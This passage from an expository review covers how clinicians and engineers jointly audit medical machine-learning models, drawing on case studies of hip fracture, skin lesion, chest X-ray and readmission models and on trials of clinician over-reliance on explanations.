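The plots would need to change too. Ten neighbours recorded on ordinary days would usually include no ill infants, so nobody could draw a line between two groups. The hospital could keep a reference collection in which half the infants were ill, as the study did, but the line would then be easy to misread. An infant whose dot lies exactly on it has a measurement that is equally common in ill and healthy infants. That infant has a 50% chance of being ill in the balanced data, but on the ward the risk would still be about 0.25%, the same as before the measurement.

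A hospital might instead use the model only when a doctor already suspects an infection. The share of infected infants would then be much higher and closer to the share in the study. But the doctor would need to distinguish infected infants from those who look infected and are not, such as the 12 doubtful cases in Bury and colleagues' group. The Trakya controls were healthy, so neither the models' specificity nor the three correct readings of the plots apply to that decision.

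## What engineers and clinicians each contribute to the review

In the Trakya review, the clinicians knew that a heart rate pattern can be ordinary at 25 weeks and alarming at 31, and the engineers knew how to turn that into a distance formula. Few projects bring the two groups together in this way. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 69 studies of explainable AI in cancer care, 83% of which did not involve clinicians. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that clinicians rarely inspect the trained model.

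### Who is placed to see which fault

The engineers have the code and the database and can rerun the model. The clinicians know how illnesses develop, why staff order a test and what happens to a patient after a misclassification. The two groups therefore tend to notice different faults, but each often needs the other's help to confirm them.

| Fault | Who usually finds it | What the other group adds |
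|---|---|---|
| Leakage (the model has information it would lack in real use) | Engineers, by checking dates and how they split the patients | Clinicians know when staff really enter each value |
| Coding errors, such as a zero for "not measured" | Engineers, by plotting the recorded values | Clinicians know which values are possible in a living patient |
| Missing-data effects | Engineers, by testing whether a blank predicts the outcome | Clinicians know why nobody ordered the test |
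| Unstable explanations | Engineers, by rerunning the method | Clinicians can say whether the differences would change what they check |
| Implausible physiology | Clinicians | Engineers can check whether the pattern comes from a handful of patients |
| Treatment effects | Clinicians | Engineers can find out whether the database records the treatment |
| Wrong labels | Clinicians, by reading the records | Engineers can pick out the cases most worth rereading |
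| Dangerous consequences | Clinicians | Engineers can count the patients affected at each threshold |

Missing data shows why the last column matters. An engineer sees only that many blood test results are missing, but Burns and colleagues point out that hospitals in different areas order these tests by different local rules. A model can therefore use a missing result to infer where a patient was treated, and link that location to the outcome.

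In Glasgow, the team dropped tests with results for fewer than 40% of patients and let the model handle the remaining missing values. The one difference the data scientists had found was that patients with more complete results had been to hospital more recently, which the team judged acceptable. It may be, but recent hospital visits can be a sign of illness, so a missing result could still carry information about risk.

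### A readmission model with the wrong start date

The Glasgow project also produced a fault that either the clinicians or the data scientists could have mishandled alone. The clinicians, from the local health service, and the data scientists, from the company Lenus Health, wanted to predict which patients with chronic lung disease would return to hospital within 90 days of going home.

At a session on an early version of the model, the SHAP values showed that patients with a long hospital stay in the past year were at lower risk of readmission. The clinicians had not expected this. The data scientists investigated and found that they had started the 90-day readmission window at admission instead of discharge. Anyone who stayed in hospital for 90 days or more could not be readmitted within the window, so the model had learned to associate long stays with low risk. The mistake affected shorter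 stays too, because a patient who went home after 30 days had only 60 days left to return.

The team could not have found this from accuracy figures, since the test set used the same definition. Engineers working alone would have had little reason to object to an input that predicted the label well. Clinicians working alone might have explained the pattern away, for example by supposing that patients who stay longer go home in better health. Or they might have asked to remove the input, a remedy Burns and colleagues suggest for biased inputs. Removing it would have made the plot look right but left the outcome wrongly defined for every patient. The team corrected the window instead.

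Burns and colleagues say they might not have found the fault without the explanations. That is plausible, although a table of readmission rates by length of stay would also have shown a rate of zero for the longest stays, if somebody had thought to make one. The team reviewed its other model, which predicts death within 12 months, in the same kind of session, and nobody found anything obviously wrong. The evidence from Glasgow is therefore one fault found in reviews of two models, reported by the people who built them.

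### Approval and monitoring in Glasgow

The explanation session is the fifth of nine stages in the framework. Later, the data scientists write an approval report that covers the data, the training, the list of inputs, performance overall and in each demographic group, and both global and local explanations. The clinicians receive the report before a structured meeting where the group decides whether the model is fit for use. If it isn't, the team goes back to an earlier stage, and the new version must go through the same approval.

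Some decisions in this process look technical but need clinical judgement. The team set the mortality model's threshold at 0.25 partly because the lung team could review the number of patients the model would flag. An engineer can calculate that number for any threshold but can't say how many patients a busy team has time for.

The group also accepted the model's lower sensitivity in people under 65, reasoning that younger patients die less often. The lower death rate helps explain the gap, because fewer younger patients reach any fixed threshold. But the model is still more likely to miss a younger patient who will die within the year, and the clinicians have to decide whether that matters for the care they plan to offer.

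Once a model is in use, Burns and colleagues recommend regular discussions about whether it still performs well and whether its explanations still make sense, because treatments and the ways staff record them change. The team had wanted to give clinicians software that tracks such changes, but it required the training data and the live data to be in the same place, which the data protection arrangements did not allow. They therefore had to rely more on the discussions to notice changes.

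### The medical algorithmic audit

The audit that Liu and colleagues propose divides the work between developers, who can change the model, and users, who can change only how the hospital uses it. They adapted it from a general procedure for auditing AI. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the model is for, how it should improve care, and which mistakes would be unacceptable.
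2. **Mapping.** They follow the data through the model and the patient through the clinic, list what could go wrong and rank the risks.
3. **Collecting material.** They gather descriptions of the data, earlier test results, any explanations and, if possible, access to the model.
4. **Testing.** They look for common features among the errors, measure performance in subgroups, and change the inputs to see what makes the model fail.
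5. **Reflection.** They decide whether the hospital can go on using the model and what has to change, write a report and plan the next audit.

The mapping step uses failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team examines how each stage of a process could fail and what would follow. The team scores each possible failure for severity, likely frequency and how well existing checks would catch it in time, then combines the scores into a risk priority number.

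Suppose a hospital scores each type of error from 1 to 4 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice, with 4 the worst, and multiplies the three scores. A model that misses infections when blood results arrive late might score 4, 2 and 3, which makes 24. A model that raises false alarms when someone enters a weight in pounds might score 2, 3 and 1, which makes 6. The hospital would deal with the late results first. Engineers can estimate how often results arrive late, but a clinician has to judge how much harm a delay would do and whether a nurse would notice the error.

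A rare failure that could kill someone (4 × 1 × 2) gets the same number, 8, as a frequent one that hardly matters (1 × 4 × 2). Liu and colleagues say that hospitals should use the number only to rank risks and should not treat any value as safe. They also warn that the method can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. It can rank only the failures that somebody on the team has imagined, so the testing step includes an open-ended search through the errors.

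After the tests, developers and hospital staff can fix problems in different ways. Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, move the threshold, or change the instructions about which patients it is for. Hospital staff can add a human check, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it. If a model responds to the left and right markers on chest X-rays, for example, the developer can retrain it, while the hospital can standardise where staff place the markers. The hospital's fix may be quicker, since a regulator may need to review the model again if the developer changes it substantially.

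Liu and colleagues caution that restricting a model's use can also cause harm, because a group of patients sent down a different care pathway may receive worse care. They suggest that developers and users agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the hospital stops using the model immediately.

This split matters because a hospital that buys a model may have no developer at the meeting. Liu and colleagues argue that the hospital can still do most of the audit if it can run the model on new cases and see its outputs. They consider access to the full training data a low priority, partly because a model can make almost no errors on its training data but many on new patients.

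Liu and colleagues propose the audit and illustrate it with a hip fracture detector, but they don't compare it with simpler ways of finding errors. They also leave open who should carry it out, since few people have both the clinical and the computing skills. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to do regular audits.

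### Why a ranking of inputs was not enough

Both frameworks assume that clinicians can make good use of what the engineers show them. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this assumption with 70 healthcare assistants, paramedics, trainees and nurses who had all cared for people with diabetes. Most participants were under 30.

The participants worked with a model that predicts diabetes, trained on the records of Pima women in the United States. It was 80% accurate on test data. The records had several known problems, including an abnormally high number of zeros. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the accuracy by changing the training data. They could remove inputs, exclude patients with values outside limits they chose, or let the software correct problems automatically. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three dashboards, all of them global:

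| Dashboard | What it showed | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The spread of values for each input, unusual values and a data quality score | 25 |
| Model | A SHAP ranking of the inputs and the model's main decision rules | 27 |
| Both | Everything above | 18 |

Of the 18 people who saw both, 16 improved the model. This group reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the others but found the task more demanding. The paper reports that 59% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model. Those percentages match 16 of 27 and 10 of 25, so either the percentages or the group sizes are probably swapped in the paper. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant.

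Interviews with another 30 health workers suggest why the ranking was of limited use. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had opinions about which inputs mattered. One said that glucose was the most important and that some specialists would add insulin but nurses would not. A nurse learns nothing new from a ranking that matches these opinions, and still doesn't know what to change if it differs from them. Another participant saw the accuracy go up after a change but could not tell why.

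One participant noticed many zeros in the data displays and suspected that they came from a fault in the system rather than from the patients. Engineers would normally be expected to find this kind of coding error. A review team should therefore show clinicians the recorded values as well as the explanations, because clinicians may recognise an impossible measurement at once.

The experiment is weak evidence about finding misclassifications. It measured success by accuracy, which can rise while a serious fault remains. Participants could try as many changes as they liked and keep the best result, so some of the improvement may have been luck. There was no group without explanations, and nobody saw local explanations, though 11 of the 30 interviewees said these would help. Six of the ten interviewees who had seen only the model dashboard worried that their changes might make the predictions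 worse, and participants suggested making such decisions as a group, which modestly supports holding a joint session.

### What regulators, clinicians and data scientists wanted

The expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator held four workshops on models that predict heart attacks (Alattal et al., 2025). The data scientists had trained three models on 10,000 synthetic patient records.

The regulators were most interested in the global explanations, because these let them compare the models. Age ranked first in the random forest, while an input called "angina heart attack" ranked first in the other two. The regulators thought such differences were a reason to examine several models before choosing one, and to prefer a simple model if it performed about as well. The clinicians wanted explanations of the predictions for individual patients and a short briefing on the medical facts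 the models used.

The data scientists thought the LIME charts were simple, but the clinicians said the charts would take too long to read on a busy ward. Engineers evidently can't judge on their own whether an explanation is readable, so explanations are worth testing on a few clinicians before the review starts.

The "angina heart attack" input also shows how clinicians could miss a fault. In the logistic regression, it multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 53. A doctor may see nothing odd in that, since earlier heart disease does raise the risk. An engineer should still check the dates, in case the input partly records the event the model is supposed to predict.

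They discussed a false alarm that the neural network had predicted with 97% confidence, mainly because the patient was over 75 and heavy and had a history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. These reasons were medically sound, so the clinicians had nothing to object to. The regulators suggested that patients in such false alarms might have had a heart attack after the data ended. With real patients, an engineer could look up when the records stopped and a clinician could read the later notes, but neither check is possible with synthetic patients.

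### A review session, step by step

These sources describe most of what a review session needs, though none of them describes the whole of it. The following procedure combines them and fills the gaps by inference:

1. **Choose the cases.** Engineers select misclassified patients and correctly classified ones. Liu and colleagues recommend having correct cases for comparison, and a pilot study by Alattal and colleagues used eight correct predictions and two errors. Hiding from the reviewers which are which is an inference.
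2. **Judge independently.** Each clinician reads the patient's record and gives a diagnosis, with the main reasons, before seeing the model's output. This comes from the same pilot study.
3. **Write separate opinions.** Each reviewer then sees the prediction and its explanation and writes down whether to question it, and why. The engineers do the same for the data and the code. This step is an inference.
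4. **Discuss.** The group compares its opinions, looks at the global explanations and works out where each suspicious pattern comes from. Burns and colleagues describe such sessions, and Liu and colleagues also want developers and users to work together.
5. **Decide.** The group keeps, changes, restricts or withdraws the model and records its reasons. The approval report and the audit report both serve this purpose.
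6. **Retest.** Engineers run the changed model on new patients, and the group approves it again. Both frameworks call for repeated review. Rerunning the cases that the old model got right, to make sure the repair has not spoiled them, is an inference.

The team needs to review correct predictions too in order to measure its false-alarm rate. The Trakya review did not measure this rate. If reviewers question six of ten misclassified cases but also five of ten correct ones, their doubts barely help identify misclassifications.

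The team should treat the clinicians' independent judgement as a record of what they thought, not as the truth. In the pilot study, most of the eight clinicians recognised all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk ones. After seeing the model's output, they changed their diagnosis in five of six disagreements, once from right to wrong. The model's influence was visible only because the clinicians had committed to a diagnosis beforehand.

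Reviewers write their opinions separately before the discussion because a junior doctor or an engineer may keep quiet about a doubt if a senior consultant speaks first. If four reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of 20 cases, this takes more than 13 hours of their combined time.

The retest needs enough new patients to be convincing. If the old model failed in 20% of patients with a certain condition, it would have a 33% chance of getting all five of five new ones right by luck. It takes 14 such patients to bring that chance below 5%. Engineers should work out the number before the retest, and clinicians can say how long the hospital will take to see that many.

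### What guidelines and rules ask for

Reporting guidelines require part of this. According to Liu and colleagues, SPIRIT-AI, the guideline for protocols of clinical trials that test AI, and CONSORT-AI, the guideline for reports of their results, both include an analysis of errors as a minimum requirement. Neither covers a model that a hospital introduces without a trial. In the United States, under the Food and Drug Administration guidance that Liu and colleagues quoted in 2022, manufacturers seeking premarket approval should describe the disease and the patients a device is for, and put any differences related to sex or ethnicity in the labelling. Auditors can compare that description with how a hospital uses the model. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output and override it, but as of October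 2026 these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. In the UK, the regulator, the MHRA, is still exploring the question with companies and clinicians. Its *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes an online workshop held on 18 March 2025 as part of a pilot programme that uses real products to study the regulatory problems of medical AI.

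## Audits that found faults behind high accuracy

Liu and colleagues illustrate their audit procedure with a hip fracture detector that also provides some of the best evidence that reviewing a model's errors is worthwhile. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the detector outperformed five radiologists but still had faults that could have harmed patients.

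### A hip fracture detector that outperformed radiologists

The researchers had trained a neural network on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11% of which showed a fracture. To compare it with doctors, they randomly picked 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients whose images they had not used to develop the model. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the 400 images on diagnostic-quality screens. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists as a group.

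Part of that margin comes from the scoring. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two less certain options in between, and only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The model still performed very well, finding 191 of the 200 fractures with one false alarm at its preset threshold of 0.62.

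The researchers then ran the model, without retraining it, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured.

| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The AUC hardly changed, but at the preset threshold the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could be from 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide figure. The model still gave fractured hips higher scores than healthy ones, but many of the scores were much lower than in Adelaide. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back above 95%, and they chose that value after seeing the results. Another hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to find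 the right threshold before using the model.

A local explanation would have helped little here, because a model can use the right part of the bone and still produce scores too low to reach the threshold.

The audit re-examined the 400 Adelaide images. The researchers first compared results by age, sex and type of fracture and found nothing alarming, although the model, which outperformed the radiologists overall, did worse than they did on nine subtle fractures (an AUC of 0.964 against their 0.982). Nine cases are too few to draw firm conclusions, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tested the same model on 643 fractures in their 2019 work on hidden stratification, and its sensitivity was 90% for subtle fractures compared with 98% overall.

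A radiologist then reviewed each of the ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones appeared repeatedly. The team searched all 400 images for abnormal bones and found six hips with either a severely deformed femoral head or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

Three errors in six images is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. If the ten errors were randomly distributed, six images chosen beforehand would include three or more of them less than once in 4,000 tries. However, the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors, so that figure overstates the evidence. The researchers accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable and say that an audit is meant to discover possible problems.

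At the 14% fracture rate seen in practice, the model's sensitivity was 94.5% and its specificity 99.1%. These rates imply about 70 errors across the 4,577 images in the full validation set, and the radiologist read ten of them. Looking for abnormal bones among the other 60 or so would have been an easy way to test the suspected failure mode further.

One of the ten errors was a fracture so badly displaced that a human reader would have spotted it easily. The subgroup results did not reveal this error because AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, and it was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures.

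The researchers used Grad-CAM heat maps to investigate this error. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when the bone was clearly broken there. In the missed case, the outer edge was broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve on the inside. That curve may have led the model to classify the hip as intact.

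This is a good hypothesis, but it rests on a single case, as the researchers point out. Engineers could test it by collecting other displaced fractures that leave the curve looking intact. The radiologist had found the error before the heat maps suggested a cause. The other six errors were all missed fractures with no obvious feature in common.

### Generated images of skin lesions

Heat maps are less useful in dermatology, because colour, texture and shape all occupy the same patch of skin. Alex DeGrave, Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford therefore used counterfactual images in an audit published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from Washington's computer science school, describes the method:

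1. Engineers trained an image generator alongside the classifier.
2. For each photograph of a lesion, the generator produced two realistic variants, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
3. Dermatologists said which variant looked more like melanoma and listed the differences between the two.
4. The team counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it pushed the classifier.

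Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reports that two dermatologists assessed thousands of pairs of images for five classifiers. One classifier was an early version of ModelDerm, which later received approval in Europe, and two were the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection.

All five classifiers relied at least partly on features that dermatologists use, including darker pigment, irregular pigment patterns, more colours and the blue-white veil (a bluish area under a whitish film). But one or more classifiers also responded to hair or to the pinkness of the skin around the lesion, neither of which normally has diagnostic value. Pinkness can result from the lighting, and darker images and cooler colours changed one classifier's output.

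The audit also helped separate two kinds of misclassification. The classifier labeled some benign lesions malignant because they were darkly pigmented. These were acceptable false alarms, since a dermatologist would probably have taken a biopsy of those lesions too. Other errors came from irrelevant features and were faults to repair. An engineer who sees only the scores can't tell the two kinds apart.

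This is the clearest example of the two groups finding something together. The engineers could generate the pairs but could not tell which differences were medically relevant, and without the pairs the dermatologists could not have known what changed the classifier's answer. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists on the research team, suggests that the training images may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. A developer with access to the training data could check this guess by counting them.

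If a generator adds hair and darkens the lesion in the same image, the image pair doesn't show which change mattered, or whether both did. To measure how many patients the classifier gets wrong because of hair, researchers would have to change only the hair in real photographs and count the predictions that flip. Counting the pairs in which hair appears doesn't measure this. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents another way of making such images but leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for auditing.

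### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They first suspected a problem because the X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so a model could score well just by recognising the collection.

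The researchers trained models on data assembled in the same way. According to the Allen School (2021), the models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The researchers then used heat maps and generated images to look for the reason, and found that the models relied on text markers, such as the letters that show left and right, and on how the patient was positioned. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* also reports that the drop in performance came before the search for shortcuts.

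The external test therefore exposed the failure, and the explanations identified its cause. In their preprint, DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on external data do not prove that a model relies on real signs of disease. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying down, for example, a model that responds to the patient's position could pass an external test at the second hospital. Explanations could still reveal this shortcut. Joseph Janizek adds that the models can seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

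Removing the text markers would not necessarily have fixed these models. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. These properties affect the whole image, so a heat map can't pinpoint them. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with blur.

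### Chest drains and surgical ink

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had one. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

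About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had already been treated with a drain, so they dominated the overall score. The model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The radiologist found this by reading the errors, without a model explanation. A heat map might have highlighted the drain in patients the model classified correctly. The patients it missed had no drain to highlight, so someone who looked only at explanations of the errors might not have seen the cause.

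The researchers' clustering program came close to the same result. In its low-error group, 84% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain, compared with 17% in its high-error group. Anyone comparing the groups would have had a good chance of noticing this difference, although the researchers already knew what to look for. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later applied an automatic search for poorly performing subgroups to two public collections and again found differences in the share of drains. It also showed that a gap in performance between men and women was no longer statistically significant once both sexes had the same share of drains. A fairness audit would have reported the difference between the sexes without revealing that drains accounted for much of it.

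Surgical ink allows a cleaner test because researchers can add it deliberately. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment with a melanoma classifier approved for medical use in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin with a violet surgical pen, then cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

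| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| False alarms, of 107 benign moles | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, although the AUC fell by less than 0.05. As with the hip fracture model at Stanford, most scores moved in the same direction, so the ranking changed much less than the classifications. Heat maps linked the false alarms to the ink, but the paired photographs had already established the effect.

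The cropped images produced even fewer false alarms than the images without ink. The ink can't explain that difference, so something else around the lesions may have been misleading the classifier, or the classifier may work better when the lesion fills the picture. A team that stopped investigating once the heat maps marked the ink could have missed this.

### Audits from 2026

*External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) evaluates a commercial product on 642 people who had X-rays of the hip or pelvis after an injury. Overall sensitivity was 87% and specificity 86%. In patients with an old fracture, specificity was only 29%, so the tool would have falsely flagged about seven in ten of those without a new fracture. The confidence interval, 13% to 51%, suggests that this group had only about two dozen patients, but even the upper end is far below the overall specificity.

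The tool's sensitivity also varied with the site of the injury, from 95% for fractures of the femoral neck to 58% for fractures of the hip socket. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 28% to 85%. The researchers found all of this without model explanations, but they needed the clinical knowledge that old fractures, surgical metal and worn joints make these X-rays hard to read. Staff can easily act on the result by treating the tool's alarm with more suspicion when they see an old fracture on the X-ray.

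Similar problems affect newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines general-purpose and medical models, including MedGemma, and finds that good average accuracy can hide very poor performance on particular findings. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels so that apparent differences between groups would not come from differences in disease. They also repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because the labels in the larger public collection came from written reports and were less reliable.

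Automatic clustering can find subgroups that nobody has labelled, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a weakness in it. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as those between scanners, so clusters based on the network's internal values may not separate the images that a particular scanner has spoiled.

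### How much credit explanations deserve

The table lists the faults separately, because a single audit sometimes found several in different ways.

| Model | Headline result | Fault | Who found it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | AUC 0.994 | Sensitivity of 75% at another hospital | Research team | External dataset |
| Hip fracture | 2.5% errors | Wrong on three of six abnormal hips | Radiologist | Reading the errors, then a subgroup test |
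| Hip fracture | AUC 1.000 for displaced fractures | Missed an obvious displaced fracture | Radiologist | Reading the errors; heat maps suggested a cause |
| Five skin-lesion classifiers | Already in research or consumer use | Responded to hair, pink skin or lighting | Dermatologists and engineers | Explanation (counterfactual images) |
| COVID-19 X-rays | High accuracy on images from the same sources | Relied on text markers and positioning | Engineers, two of them also training as doctors | External dataset; explanations identified the cause |
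| Pneumothorax | AUC 0.87 | AUC of 0.77 without a chest drain | Radiologist | Reading the errors, then a subgroup test |
| Melanoma | AUC 0.969 | Ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58 | Research team | Deliberate change to the images; heat maps agreed |
| Commercial fracture tool | Sensitivity 87%, specificity 86% | Specificity of 29% with old fractures | Research team | Subgroup test |
| Vision-language models | Good average accuracy | Failure on particular findings | Research team | Subgroup test |

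An explanation revealed the fault first in only one of the nine rows, the skin-lesion classifiers. In three others, an explanation suggested or supported a cause after another method had exposed the problem. None of the audits that used explanations had a second team look for the same faults without them, so even the skin-lesion result doesn't show that explanations were necessary.

These nine published faults are not a representative sample, and all of them involve images, which are usually explained with a coloured patch that the reader has to interpret. Explanations have worked better for models that use hospital records. In Glasgow, SHAP values led the team to the wrongly defined readmission window, and readable rules exposed the asthma effect in the pneumonia data. Reviewers can more easily object to a named input that lowers risk when it should raise it than to a coloured patch over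 a hip. But the Glasgow and pneumonia findings are also single cases, described by people who worked on the projects.

The evidence is stronger for involving clinicians than for using explanations. A radiologist found the chest drains and the abnormal bones by reviewing errors, then added labels for both to the test data, which had none. In the dermatology audit, the generated images were useful only because dermatologists could name what differed and judge whether it mattered.

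Unlike error review, explanations can also be used to examine correct predictions. The COVID-19 models made few mistakes on images from their own sources, so a radiologist would have had few errors to review. A hospital without outside data would not have seen the drop in performance either, and explanations might have been its best chance of noticing the shortcut. It is uncertain whether they would have been enough, because DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut when they looked at the heat maps.

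## Whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction when they see its explanation

An audit team knows it is looking for faults, but a doctor who sees a prediction for a new patient usually has no warning that anything is wrong. To test whether an explanation can provide that warning, researchers have shown clinicians wrong predictions and measured how often they accept them.

### A trial with deliberately biased predictions

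The largest of these experiments is a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. It gave the symptoms, examination findings, blood results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

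According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw the first two patients without an AI prediction, the next six with one, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

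The last column below is calculated from the published changes.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction (baseline) | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

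The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Most of the loss was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of conditions the patients did not have. Heat maps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map that highlights areas outside the lungs, because the model was responding to signs of age such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered explanations like this one obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

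The trial can't show why they didn't. Some clinicians may not have known what the colours meant, some may have ignored them, and some may have noticed the odd heat map but still been influenced by the prediction. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

### What the interval excludes

The 95% interval for the benefit of heat maps with the biased model runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have made matters slightly worse, had no effect or helped a fair amount. This range is too wide to conclude that explanations don't help.

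The interval does exclude the possibility that explanations fully offset the harm from biased predictions. A clinician who recognised and ignored every biased prediction would return to the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, a gain of 11.3 points. The best estimate of the gain from explanations is 2.3 points, about a fifth of that, and the top of the interval is less than two-thirds of it. A hospital that relied on heat maps to protect patients from this model would still have made less accurate diagnoses than it would have without the model.

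A larger trial could show whether the small benefit is real. If the estimate stayed at 2.3 points, the trial would need more than four times as many clinicians for the result to be statistically significant. The practical conclusion would be much the same, because clinicians would still make most of the additional errors.

Heat maps added 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased one. If clinicians had been using them to detect bad predictions, the gain with the biased model would probably have been much larger.

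The trial has limits. The participants were younger than average, answered a web survey, and were clinicians who make treatment decisions rather than specialists who might understand the explanations better. The baseline cases always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison with later cases. Tiredness would not have affected the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

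### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong output when the reader could have known better. The Michigan clinicians over-relied on the biased model, because they were less accurate with its predictions than with none. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting output that is better than one's own judgement.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance and under-reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow an estimate that is worse than their own, and under-rely on it when they don't follow one that is better. For example, if the true age is 210 days and a sonographer estimates 200, moving towards a model's estimate of 230 would be over-reliance, while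 ignoring an estimate of 212 would be under-reliance.

They also measured how far each clinician moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means the clinician adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 when clinicians saw only predictions and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not significant. The share of estimates showing appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant either.

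In this study, clinicians with explanations under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. That is understandable, because the model's average error was 9.4 days and theirs, without help, was 23.5. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the task was unfamiliar. If a model is much more accurate than the clinicians using it, an explanation that makes them follow the model more often will improve their average results even if it doesn't help them recognise wrong predictions.

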